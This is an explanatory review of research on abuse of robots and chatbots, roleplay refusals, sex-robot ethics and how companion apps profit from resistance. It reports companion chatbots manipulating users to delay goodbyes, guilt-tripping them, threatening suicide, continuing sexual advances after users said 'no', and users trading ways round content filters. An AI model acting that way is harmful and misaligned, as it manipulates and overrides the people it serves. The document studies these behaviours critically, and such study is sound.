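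Curiosity may also have opposite effects, depending on what makes the robot react. Two of Horstmann and colleagues' participants left the robot on because they wanted to see what it would do, and switching it off would have ended the interaction. In the shopping centre, the robot reacted when it was blocked, so a curious child had a reason to keep blocking it. If so, showing distress should protect a system when mistreatment would end the interaction, and put it at risk when mistreatment keeps the interaction going.

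The restrained participants were mostly students and the abusers were mostly between 5 and 9 years old, but the two groups also differed in their surroundings, who was with them and what they were doing to the robot, so these studies can't isolate the effect of age. Adults abuse robots too. Horstmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, although it was a simple device that may not have seemed alive.

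Other people's presence may explain more. The participants in the German and American experiments were alone with the robot but may have suspected that someone would find out what they did. Horstmann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably felt observed. Participants may therefore have held back out of embarrassment. Children in groups at a shopping centre were watched by friends who might be amused or join in, and wanting to impress them may have encouraged the mistreatment.

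A display of distress can also affect bystanders directly. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which a robot's emotional reactions led bystanders to defend it, and another in which other robots' reactions had a similar effect. Both studies used small robots and only two people at a time, so nobody knows whether strangers in a busy shopping centre would do the same. If they did, a robot's distress could reduce abuse even when the abusers enjoyed it, because bystanders would step in.

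The last explanation is that the display changes what consequences an abuser expects. Pleading may suggest that the robot is an easy target, which fits Worswick's experience that Mitsuku's patience encouraged bullies. Anger suggests that continuing could have consequences for the abuser, and if the robot escapes, the abuser loses the target. Nishiwaki and colleagues also mention an early, anecdotal report of boys being aggressive toward a social robot, in which angry expressions reduced the aggression and other emotional expressions tended to make it worse.

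But a robot that gets angry and never acts on it is making an empty threat. One child in Nishiwaki and colleagues' experiment remarked that robots don't hit, though a person might. Each child met the furious version for only six minutes, so the experiment can't show whether children would stop believing the threat after a week. If they did, they could still enjoy making the robot shout.

### How far this applies to text chat

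The experiment by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz comes closest to a chatbot because it tested written as well as spoken protest. For half of the 42 participants, the robot's words appeared on a laptop screen with a beep, and an emoticon replaced its sobbing. Eleven of these 21 left the red tower standing, compared with 8 of the 21 who heard the robot speak. The difference was not statistically significant. Briggs and colleagues concluded that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although fewer people left the tower standing when the robot spoke.

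All 11 people who held back after a written protest explained why. Ten mentioned the robot's reluctance, and one mentioned its crying posture. That suggests a written protest can stop people without a humanlike voice, but the robot was still in the room, kneeling with its head in its hands. This experiment also had no group without a protest, so the evidence that protest made a difference comes from the earlier version, in which everyone toppled the tower if the robot said nothing.

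Chatbot users also behave differently from the people in these experiments. The robot studies measured blocking, hitting, switching off and knocking down towers, whereas the most common abuse in *ConvAbuse* was sexual harassment. Someone who sends a chatbot sexual messages may want an embarrassed or frightened reply, and none of the robot experiments tested that.

A user can also undo a conversation more easily than a participant could rebuild the tower. After a chatbot protests, the user can often regenerate the reply or start a new chat without the protest. This may make the harm seem less real. It also lets a curious user try several insults and compare the responses.

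Most people chat with an AI in private, without bystanders who might intervene or friends who might encourage them. The absence of friends might reduce escalation, but users can still find an audience later by sharing screenshots. A chatbot can't move toward an adult as the Osaka robot did. The closest it can come is ending the conversation, which a later section covers.

In the shopping centre, a child could enjoy pushing the robot or showing off even if it stayed silent. In a private text chat, people who want a reaction have little to enjoy except what the chatbot writes, so a dull reply should discourage them more than silence from the robot would have discouraged the children. For the same reason, a show of distress or fury would be more attractive to people who want a reaction, although it might still stop someone who had been rude without thinking.

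Repetition may weaken even that effect. Horstmann and colleagues' participants heard a single plea from a robot most of them had never encountered before, and some left it on partly because the plea surprised them or made them curious. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could see the same protest dozens of times. They would soon learn that it has no consequences, and might find it easy to ignore even if it once made them hesitate.

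## Roleplay in which the user overrides a character's "no"

A chat log in which a user mistreats a chatbot can look much like one in which a user is writing a story, because in both the AI's character says "no" and the user keeps pushing. But in a story, the user may have asked for the "no". Someone who sets up an interrogation wants a suspect who denies everything, and someone writing a romance between enemies wants the enemy to stay hostile for a while, because the scene depends on the character's resistance.

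A system can't treat every "no" in a roleplay as a reason to stop. But if any "no" might be part of the plot, users can't tell when the system itself is refusing. The system needs a separate way to refuse that users can't mistake for dialogue.

### Two kinds of "no"

A refusal made in character is part of the story and can change as the plot develops, but one made out of character comes from the system or the platform and should stay the same whatever happens in the story.

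Adults who act out scenes of resistance with each other also need to tell a character's "no" from a real one, and many use a safeword. They choose a word beforehand that wouldn't come up in the scene, such as "red", and agree to stop as soon as either of them says it. "No" and "stop" can then be part of the act. A safeword works only if people keep it out of the dialogue and never argue when someone says it.

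The comparison with AI is imperfect because a safeword withdraws the consent of a person who could be hurt, whereas an out-of-character refusal is usually based on a company's rule. A person can also ignore a partner's safeword and carry on, but a chatbot user can't continue a scene that the system won't write.

Suppose an adult user plays a crime boss and the AI plays Vera, a forger in her forties who owes him money. The user has described Vera as stubborn. When the boss orders her to forge a passport, she says, "No, I'm finished with that." He threatens to call in the debt, they bargain, and she gives in. Her reluctance made the scene interesting, and nothing has gone wrong.

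The boss then demands that Vera spend the night with him. The app doesn't allow scenes of sexual coercion, so the model has Vera say, "No, you don't own me." The user can't tell this "no" from the last one, because the same character says it in the same voice. A threat worked last time, so he has the boss make a worse one. Vera replies more sharply. Ten messages later, the model has written a long scene of menace while trying to avoid a worse one, and the user has found that he enjoys threatening Vera.

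The app could separate the two refusals by pausing the story and showing a notice in a different typeface, without Vera's name. The notice would say that the app doesn't write scenes in which someone is forced into sex, and offer to resume the story from after the boss has left. The user may be disappointed, but he would know that another threat won't help.

Out-of-character refusals need to be rare as well as clear. If the app had interrupted when Vera refused to forge the passport, it would have spoiled a harmless story and taught the user to ignore its notices.

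A system should never write sexual content involving a minor, even in fiction or when a character appears to agree. If a user asks for it, the system should leave the story and refuse immediately.

### Limits that sound like flirting

The confusion in Vera's second scene also seems to happen in practice. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a platform modelled on Character.AI, with GPT-4.1 playing the characters. Over a week, 102 adults in Australia who had used similar apps exchanged 17,305 pairs of messages with it. When users made explicit sexual requests, the characters refused in character, typically by joking, changing the subject or setting a firm boundary.

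In one example, a user made a crude advance to a character called Angel Dust. He answered that he didn't do "the X-rated show for free", then asked whether the user had any better pick-up lines. The model itself may have been refusing, but the reply reads as flirting, and the question invites another attempt. The user's mood, which participants reported by choosing an emoji, fell from 5 to 3. Deng and colleagues found that mood sometimes dropped like this after an explicit refusal and sometimes didn't change.

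Only 23 of the message pairs counted as sexual, so there were few cases to judge from. Violence was much more common, at 1,658 pairs or nearly 10%, and the characters rarely refused it. A user whose character has just helped with a beheading in the roleplay has little reason to expect it to refuse anything else, and may take its first refusal as banter.

In separate interviews with 16 users, one man described repeatedly starting sexual conversations with a female character. He said he had to be "very careful" not to take them further, because "the system can give you anything". He was testing boundaries, but he mentioned only his own and none set by the character.

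Leaving the story can also do harm if the system does it badly. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed about 5,400 Reddit posts and their comments. One user found comfort in crying to an AI character during a depressive spell, until it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. The user wasn't trying to override anything, but the same abrupt change of voice could upset someone absorbed in a roleplay.

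### Who holds the power

The best evidence about popular characters points mostly to male chatbots dominating women, though people who worry about this kind of roleplay tend to picture a man dominating a female chatbot. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025. It closely examined two English-language samples, one of the 1,468 characters with the most messages or upvotes and one of 1,000 characters chosen at random.

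| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Possessive or obsessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A dangerous or inescapable situation | 10% | 10% |

Of the popular descriptions, 88% indicated a gender. Of these, 87% included at least one male character and only 17% a female one. When an intimate story involved unequal power, the character often had more of it, for example as the user's boss or a celebrity the user admired. Characters were violent toward the user more often than the reverse, although the study doesn't report how much more often. In the dangerous situations, too, the user was more often the one wounded, captured or cornered.

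So in many of these stories, the "no" that someone overrides would be the user's. A user whose character has been kidnapped might write "let me go" and want the kidnapper to refuse. An app that always took those words literally would ruin the story, but one that never did would leave a frightened user without an obvious way to stop. Users therefore need an out-of-character "no" as well. (A later section covers characters that ignore limits users really mean.)

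Some characters do resist, but the user is meant to win them over. One description introduces a man who is abusive and hates the user, then adds that the user has "found a way to make him fall in love with you". The character had received more than 130,000 messages. The researchers point out that abusive lovers and kidnappers are common in romance novels and fan fiction, and many users may be looking for a familiar plot.

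The figures describe what creators wrote, not what happened in the chats, and a user could choose a mafia boss and immediately take him hostage. The violence category is broad enough to include characters who would kill to protect the user and characters whose job implies violence, and the researchers say the language was not overly graphic. They could study only publicly accessible characters, and someone who wants to force a character into something may keep that character private or use a site with looser rules. The study shows that domination by the user isn't the typical popular scenario, but it can't show that such domination is rare.

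The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts. Complaints that characters weren't sexual enough far outnumbered complaints that they were too sexual. Some users described filters that cut off a reply midway or interrupted the story at its climax. One reported that even cuddling and kissing set off the filter, while another said that characters could still make degrading remarks. When a reply breaks off, users can easily see that the interruption doesn't come from the character, but they can't see what the rule is. Users traded ways around the filter and congratulated each other when one worked.

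Other Reddit users were disturbed by the scenarios they found. Huang and colleagues give a paraphrased quote from someone who came across scenarios about rape and about bosses abusing employees while browsing characters. This user was "kinda freaked out", partly because the commenters seemed to think the scenarios were normal. The posts quoted on this subject express more alarm than uncertainty, but they come from people who objected to the scenarios. People who enjoy the scenarios might have explained them differently.

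### Sparrow's dilemma

Philosophers have debated a starker version of the problem, in which the character has a body. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, imagines a robot that looks like a woman and can ask for sex, agree to it or refuse. If the user persists after a refusal, the robot backs away, then shouts that he is raping it and struggles. Sparrow assumes that the robot feels nothing, so his objection is not that the user hurts it. He argues that the act represents the rape of a woman, and that this is wrong for three reasons:

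- **Effects.** Associating rape with pleasure may make the real act more attractive, in the way that advertising makes people want a drink.
- **Disrespect.** The act expresses contempt for women, whether or not it changes how anyone behaves.
- **Character.** A person who regularly enjoys simulated rape shows himself to be sexist and cruel, even if he never does it in reality.

Sparrow thinks designing such a robot expresses even more contempt than using one, because it takes a team long, deliberate work. A designer who has a better reason for giving a robot the ability to refuse isn't clearly in the right either, because some users will predictably override the refusals.

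A robot that always consents would misrepresent women as never refusing sex, and Sparrow regards the belief that women are always available as a central part of the culture that excuses rape. But if the robot can refuse, people can use it to simulate rape. Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman. He suggests making sex robots look like machines, so that sex with one represents only sex with a robot.

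One objection is that this argument would also condemn novels, films and games that depict rape and murder. Sparrow considers the reply that a robot is more dangerous because it is interactive and physically present. But he notes that realism could also make a depiction less dangerous, since critics of violent games often complain that they are too cartoonish to show what violence does. He has some sympathy for people who think fantasy should be exempt from moral judgement, but he points out that we already condemn racist depictions.

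The philosopher John Danaher is more optimistic about sex robots in general, though he says in *Building better sex robots* that he has defended an argument similar to Sparrow's about robots made for rape fantasies. He distrusts confident predictions about how robots will affect behaviour, doubts that bans would work, and thinks critics underestimate how far the meaning of these robots could change. His earlier chapter, *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), examines how critics argue from what a robot symbolises to the harm they expect it to cause.

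Danaher would rather change what the robots depict, who designs them and how people use them. His model is feminist pornography. He notes that some women enjoy fantasies of submission, so a rule against all such content would impose one idea of what women want. He describes how the director Tristan Taormino discusses performers' preferences with them at length and often includes the discussions in the film. A roleplay app could similarly prompt users to describe what they want from a scene, and list what it won't write, before the story begins.

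Sparrow's dilemma is easier to avoid in text. The dilemma depends on the user being able to carry on after the robot refuses, because the robot's body is still there. A chatbot doesn't have to write what happens next, so its characters can refuse without letting the user act out overriding them. An out-of-character notice resembles Sparrow's solution, since it comes from something that isn't pretending to be a woman.

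An app that never lets anyone override a character's sexual refusal also rules out serious fiction about assault, including stories told from the victim's side. Developers still have to decide how much of this fiction to allow.

### What happens after the refusal

Two products show why a robot's ability to say "no" isn't good or bad in itself. Frigid Farrah was a reported personality setting for Roxxxy, a sex robot from TrueCompanion. *Worldbuilding*, a forum post that reprints an article about the controversy, quotes advertising that said the robot would probably not appreciate being touched in a private area. A 2017 opinion piece in the New Statesman argued that a setting "designed to eroticise a woman's lack of consent" would make rape seem normal. TrueCompanion disputed this kind of reading. Danaher notes doubts about whether the company ever produced a working robot, so the setting may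 never have had any users.

Sergio Santos, the developer of another robot, Samantha, planned a refusal for the opposite reason, though the two robots might say exactly the same words. According to Danaher, Santos knew about the feminist criticism of sex robots and intended to answer it by giving Samantha the ability to say "no" to sex.

What happens when the user ignores these refusals matters more. If the robot keeps working as before, its refusal has no practical effect, and overriding it can become part of the appeal. If the robot goes limp and silent instead, the user is denied an entertaining reaction but still has an unresponsive body, and Sparrow points out that sex with a doll could be taken to represent sex with an unconscious or drugged woman. When a chatbot stops a scene, the user has no body to continue with, although he may be able to regenerate the reply or try another app.

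Peeters and Haselager argue in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (2019) that therapy with a robot that can refuse its user, through a "consent module", could help the user become more compassionate if a supervisor is present. The supervision seems essential, because a therapist could step in when the user ignored a refusal, whereas at home the user could practise ignoring refusals.

Sparrow doubts that treating robots well can make people good, and says that patting a robot dog doesn't make anyone kind. He allows that treating robots well might lead people to treat real people and animals better, which is what a therapist would hope for.

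*Robot sex and consent* (2017) examines whether a robot's "yes" or "no" could ever amount to real consent, giving reasons for and against thinking such consent conceivable, possible and desirable. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, begins by noting that sex with an unconscious person is wrong because that person can't consent, yet most people don't think a robot's inability to consent makes sex with it wrong. One answer is that only the person has interests that consent protects. If so, a refusal from today's robots matters because of what it represents and how it affects people, as Sparrow assumes.

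### Token resistance

Sparrow also worries about pornography in which women enjoy sex they at first refused, because it may lead men to take refusals less seriously. Psychologists use the term "token resistance" for saying "no" to sex while meaning "yes". The belief that women often do this gives men an excuse to ignore a woman's refusal.

In 1988, the psychologists Charlene Muehlenhard and Lisa Hollabaugh asked 610 women at an American university whether they had ever said no to sex when they meant yes, and about 39% said they had at least once. This is weak support for the belief that a woman's "no" means yes, because most of the women said they had never done this, and a woman who had done it once might have meant every other refusal.

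Even the 39% may be too high. Ten years later, Muehlenhard and Carie Rodgers asked students to describe such occasions in their own words, and many accounts didn't fit the definition. Some students had wanted sex but decided against it, so their "no" was sincere. Other research has found that men who believe more strongly in token resistance are less likely to regard a described assault as rape.

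In roleplay, a user can be right to think that a character's "no" is insincere, because he may have written the character to say it. The worry is that he will apply the same reasoning to people. A character who always gives in after the third refusal fits that belief. A hateful character who falls in love once the user finds the right approach also fits it, though more mildly, because his rejection turns out to be a stage of courtship. Users would not see that pattern in stories where some refusals are final, though no one seems to know how much they learn from it.

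### Practice or release

Acting out coercion might make people more likely to coerce others in real life because it is practice (the rehearsal theory), or less likely to because it is an outlet (the catharsis theory). Sparrow leans towards rehearsal but acknowledges that decades of research on pornography and violent games haven't produced a consensus. Danaher describes the evidence on pornography similarly.

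Experiments on anger have tended to contradict the idea of catharsis. In a 2002 study, Brad Bushman had students insulted, then let some of them hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them. Those who hit the bag ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had done nothing. But they were thinking about a real person who had just wronged them, which is different from enjoying a story about an invented one.

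Research on games gives the rehearsal theory some support. A 2018 meta-analysis by Anna Prescott and colleagues combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games more often were slightly more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial aggression. The effect was small, and critics dispute whether it matters in practice. These games also rarely involve persuading or forcing a character who has said "no".

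There is much less evidence from AI roleplay. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the share of message pairs that a moderation tool flagged as harassment fell from about 8% on the first day to 4% on the seventh, and the share flagged as violence fell from about 12% to 9%. These declines don't fit the idea that each session leaves people wanting something more extreme, at least within a week. But the participants were paid to chat for about ten minutes a day and may have got bored. The harassment figures are also doubtful, since one of the published examples is a harmless exchange about "fat cats".

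One interview comes closer to supporting the rehearsal theory. A user who had wanted to vent got into an increasingly hostile argument with a harsh character. The argument "fueled" the user's anger, and the character stayed "in my head" afterwards. The user reported being more likely to respond bluntly when somebody crossed a line. This is one person's account, and such bluntness may not be a bad thing.

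None of the three 2026 studies measured whether people who roleplay coercion treat their partners differently. Huang and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to coercive scenes could distort users' understanding of relationships, but they analysed forum posts and didn't test this.

The rehearsal and release theories usually assume that the user plays the aggressor, but many popular Character.AI stories imply that the user plays the victim. In that case, rehearsal might mean getting used to a controlling partner, and release might mean safely facing something frightening. One Reddit user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* acted out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because in a roleplay "I can't get hurt or hurt anyone else". A study that didn't record which role people played could find no average effect even if the roleplay helped some of them and harmed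 others.

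## How companion apps profit from resistance

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and all three tend to grow when users stay longer. A reluctant character can increase this revenue if users have a way to overcome the reluctance, such as sending more messages, coming back the next day or paying. In the roleplay described in the previous section, a character usually resisted because the user or the character's creator wanted it to. Some companies instead build the reluctance into the app and decide what will overcome it.

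### Affection that users have to earn

Ani is a flirtatious anime-style companion in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Complete Guide to Ani*, a blog post by the software vendor CyberLink, describes an affection score that runs from −10 to +15 and has five levels. Ani becomes more affectionate the more the user interacts with her, and the top level unlocks exclusive responses and animations. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had revealed the written instructions behind several characters, including Ani, so xAI chose at least part of her personality.

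The American nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, tested Grok's companions between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that users raised the relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes". They could unlock clothing for it by keeping up "streaks", and the app sent push notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including sexual ones.

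With a score like this, a refusal comes to mean "not yet". A user who wants what the top level offers can see the target and knows that more conversation will bring it closer, whereas nobody retrying a refused request knows which attempt will work. If rudeness lowers the score, it could also give someone who wants Ani's affection a reason to be kind to her, although someone who enjoys upsetting her might like watching the number fall.

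Other companies use similar designs. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps. They followed a script through each app as a new user, then explored it before and after paying, and returned after 4 and 25 hours away to see what it had sent them. They found relationship levels in three of the apps, including Paradot, which awards "relationship points". Linky, another of the five, sets daily tasks and has slot-machine games. Nomi has no levels, games or shops, so a companion app can become popular without them.

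Rauh and colleagues studied the apps' interfaces and sent only a few messages to the characters, so their evaluation can't show how much time levels add to people's chats or how many users like having levels. Some users probably do, since slow romance is a familiar kind of story and a score is one way to pace it.

### Intimacy with a price

Replika users have complained that the chatbot offers intimacy before they ask for it. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot among 154,315 Google Play Store reviews from 2017 to 2023. In 93 of the 800 (11.6%), reviewers said that it had started a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked them to pay to continue. Some reviewers received a blurred but recognisably sexual picture, followed by an advertisement for the premium plan. At the seventh message, the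 chatbot offered one reviewer blurred lingerie photos because, the reviewer wrote, it "missed me".

In these cases the character was willing but the app refused. The user couldn't get the content by persuasion but could buy it, which shows that the company didn't object to providing it. That may make other out-of-character refusals less convincing, because someone who has paid to remove one limit might reasonably wonder whether the next is also there to sell something.

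The reviewers' own refusals were often less effective. In 177 of the 800 reviews (22%), people described persistent advances, sometimes after they had said "no" or "stop". A second group of 85 complaints, which may overlap with the first, was about controls that didn't work. Users had voted down the chatbot's replies, told it to stop or chosen a non-romantic relationship. One user chose "brother" to prevent flirting, but the chatbot still flirted.

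These complaints came from a small part of Replika's audience. The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of the original collection, and harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers discarded very short and long reviews and used GPT-3.5 to find the relevant ones. They removed the model's 240 false positives by hand but didn't search for complaints it had missed. A study of complaints also leaves out people who welcomed the offer and paid.

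### Features withdrawn and filters tested

The harassment complaints peaked in December 2022, when Replika's male avatars gained the ability to send erotic selfies, a few months after the female avatars did. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Luka, the company behind Replika, from using Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka then restricted erotic roleplay, and the complaints fell considerably.

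Other users were distraught. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions earlier research in which users' reactions to losing the feature resembled grief. These people had lost something they were used to having, which is when reactance should be strongest, though they had not set out to provoke a refusal. In March 2023, Luka restored erotic roleplay for people who had joined before February, which helped those users but also showed that enough protest could reverse a company's refusal.

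Character.AI has kept its filter on sexual content despite petitions to remove it. Users share ways around the filter on Reddit, and some also use the platform to act out violence. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found "violence play", meaning combative or abusive scenes that make the user feel powerful, in 1,254 of 22,374 Reddit posts. In one scene, a character smirks and says the user isn't very intimidating, and the user turns the character's blood into dishwasher liquid.

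Violence play made up 15% of the motives the study found but appeared in only 5.6% of all posts, because most posts didn't give a motive. GPT-4o-mini labelled the motives, and in a check on 400 posts it assigned 134 where the researchers had assigned 86, so the real numbers may be lower.

The study also discusses posts about what characters should be allowed to say. One user, testing how far the platform would go, had tried to make a character mutilate someone and got no response, which the user conceded was probably "justified". Another wanted tighter limits than the platform provided and asked how to keep a story suitable for children.

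Character.AI makes testing easy. Users can swipe for another answer, delete messages or edit what a character has said, including a refusal they dislike. One user believed that an edited reply pushed the character's next reply in the same direction. The filter's refusals are harder to remove, but users can still swipe to try again with little effort, and the occasional success is the kind of reward that an earlier section linked to persistence.

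It is less clear that Character.AI profits when users test its filter. Levels and paywalls give users a defined way to spend time or money, but a filter can also annoy them enough to leave. The study gives no evidence that the company designed the filter for that purpose.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion characters may also object when the user wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of chatbot conversations for farewells such as "goodbye" and "gtg" and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. An app that detects these words can identify when a user is about to leave.

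The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six companion apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a character before the researchers' program sent a farewell chosen at random from a list. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to a farewell was emotionally manipulative. The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. It was zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

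According to the paper's abstract, the six apps responded to 43% of farewells with manipulation, but the average in its detailed results is 37.4% without Flourish and would be about 31% with it. Later accounts are closer to the detailed results. De Freitas (2026), in the summary of a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, put the rate at "over one-third", and Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, gave nearly 40% for the five apps other than Flourish.

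Some of this behavior may come from the characters' creators rather than company policy. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character whose creator made him possessive might object to a goodbye whatever the company preferred. But the companies decide which characters to promote and whether to let them behave this way.

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with a combined final sample of 3,458 American adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The program then prompted them to choose and send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave immediately or chat for up to ten more minutes.

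The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
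| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulation can raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, based on a rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained three or four messages and less than a minute and a half.

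Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed for the "one more thing". Anger helped explain why all five manipulative replies drew more messages and more words, but not why people stayed longer. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after the chat ended, so some may have described how they felt about the whole conversation.

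The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75%, the participant repeated that they were leaving, in 43% they answered politely, and in 15% they pushed back. One told the needy version, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Only 3.8% of the participants were joking or playful, so very few seem to have treated Jessie's resistance as a game. But the participants were paid volunteers who hadn't sought out a clingy companion, and people who choose one might behave differently.

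The arm-grab is the clearest case of resistance in the experiment, and it drew almost seven times as many messages as the neutral goodbye. Reactance would explain this. Counting messages is a flawed measure, though, because many of them were further attempts to leave. A company that judged replies only by message count would conclude that the arm-grab works better than the neutral goodbye.

People who read the arm-grab or "I exist solely for you" replies were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, which might hurt the company later. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and had no measurable downside, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. De Freitas adds that people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity if they sense an attempt to manipulate them.

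In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't require much of a relationship. But none of the participants had a long history with Jessie, and none had chosen when to leave. Someone with a train to catch might ignore the same message, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find it much harder to resist.

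### Break-ups and ignored refusals

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been romantically involved with an AI, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT.

One woman's experience links resistance to payment more directly than the farewell experiments do. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he angrily blocked her. The block was part of the story, and she had to send more messages to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and she told the researchers that arguing used them up "really fast, and then you have to pay for more".

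Another participant wanted to leave a Character.AI companion who insulted her and told her what to wear, but he threatened to kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real but was frightened enough to avoid AI relationships afterwards. Someone had based him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from his description rather than from a plan to retain customers. The effect on the user was the same either way, and a company can forbid such threats in both cases.

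Chen and Hiniker describe their participants' companions as designed to hold on to users. The interviews and chats show what the companions wrote, but not what the companies intended. The study also can't establish how common such behaviour is, since it included only 16 people, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their relationships.

Teenagers have described similar problems. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI relationships that a classifier judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. One user told a chatbot to stop, and it answered that it would continue. Others reported unwanted advances after asking for comfort or setting the character up as a parent. Some edited the character's messages to keep it within their limits.

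About a fifth of the posts (801) belonged to the theme that includes these cases. The theme also covers characters that got a persona's gender wrong, so fewer than 801 posts were about a character ignoring an explicit refusal. The researchers worry that a character that carries on after a clear "no" could teach teenagers that consent is negotiable. They didn't test this, but the concern is more direct than the one about token resistance in the previous section, because here the user is the one refusing and means it.

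Attachment made some of these users more willing to pay. One kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. Another wanted to see how a companion would develop "without the restrictions" and considered spending money they couldn't really afford. Some characters also seemed upset when users said they would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real.

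### Chai's evidence on moderation

Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* that safer characters can keep more users, which would give companies a business reason to restrain their characters. They all worked for Chai Research, which runs the Chai app and benefits if people believe the claim.

Researchers assigned new Chai users to one of five versions of a language model and compared how many returned after 30 days. An automated tool scored how safe each version's replies were.

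| Version of the model | Safety score | Users returning after 30 days, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Also trained on users' edits, safe ones only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Also trained on users' edits, including unsafe ones | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

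The results are mixed. Adding moderation to the least safe model increased user retention, which supports the paper's argument. But training on all of the users' edits retained more users than training only on the safe ones, which suggests that some users liked the unsafe material. Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of safety is best for retention, but five versions that differ in several ways are not enough to identify that level.

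The paper gives no group sizes or margins of error, and it has a placeholder "X" where the average reply length should be. It also measures whether people returned, which doesn't show whether they enjoyed themselves. In the farewell experiments, for example, people stayed longer without enjoying it.

More importantly, the paper doesn't describe what users saw when the moderation layer rejected something. If the app quietly substituted a safer reply, users may never have noticed a refusal. Chai's results would then be evidence for making characters milder, but little evidence of how customers react to being told "no".

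### What laws and age limits require

Most proposed American rules on companion chatbots do not address these designs. Karpas reported in August 2026 that lawmakers in nearly every state had introduced chatbot safety bills in the previous two years, hundreds in all. Most of the bills focus on transparency, for example by requiring regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. The woman whose companion threatened suicide is an example.

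New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to give such a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar aims and adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including a suggestion every three hours to take a break and measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

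Neither law specifically forbids affection levels, paid intimacy or replies that make a user feel guilty for leaving. An early draft of the California bill included a clause against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed it.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule. Since February 2025 it has prohibited purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A reply that keeps someone chatting for another minute probably doesn't meet that standard, but a character's threat to kill itself when the user breaks up with it might, depending on the user and on how the company designed the character.

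Platforms have put more of their effort into age limits. In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. When Common Sense Media finished testing Grok in January 2026, xAI's terms allowed users aged 13 and over, but those under 18 needed a parent's permission. Users who gave an age under 18 could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi.

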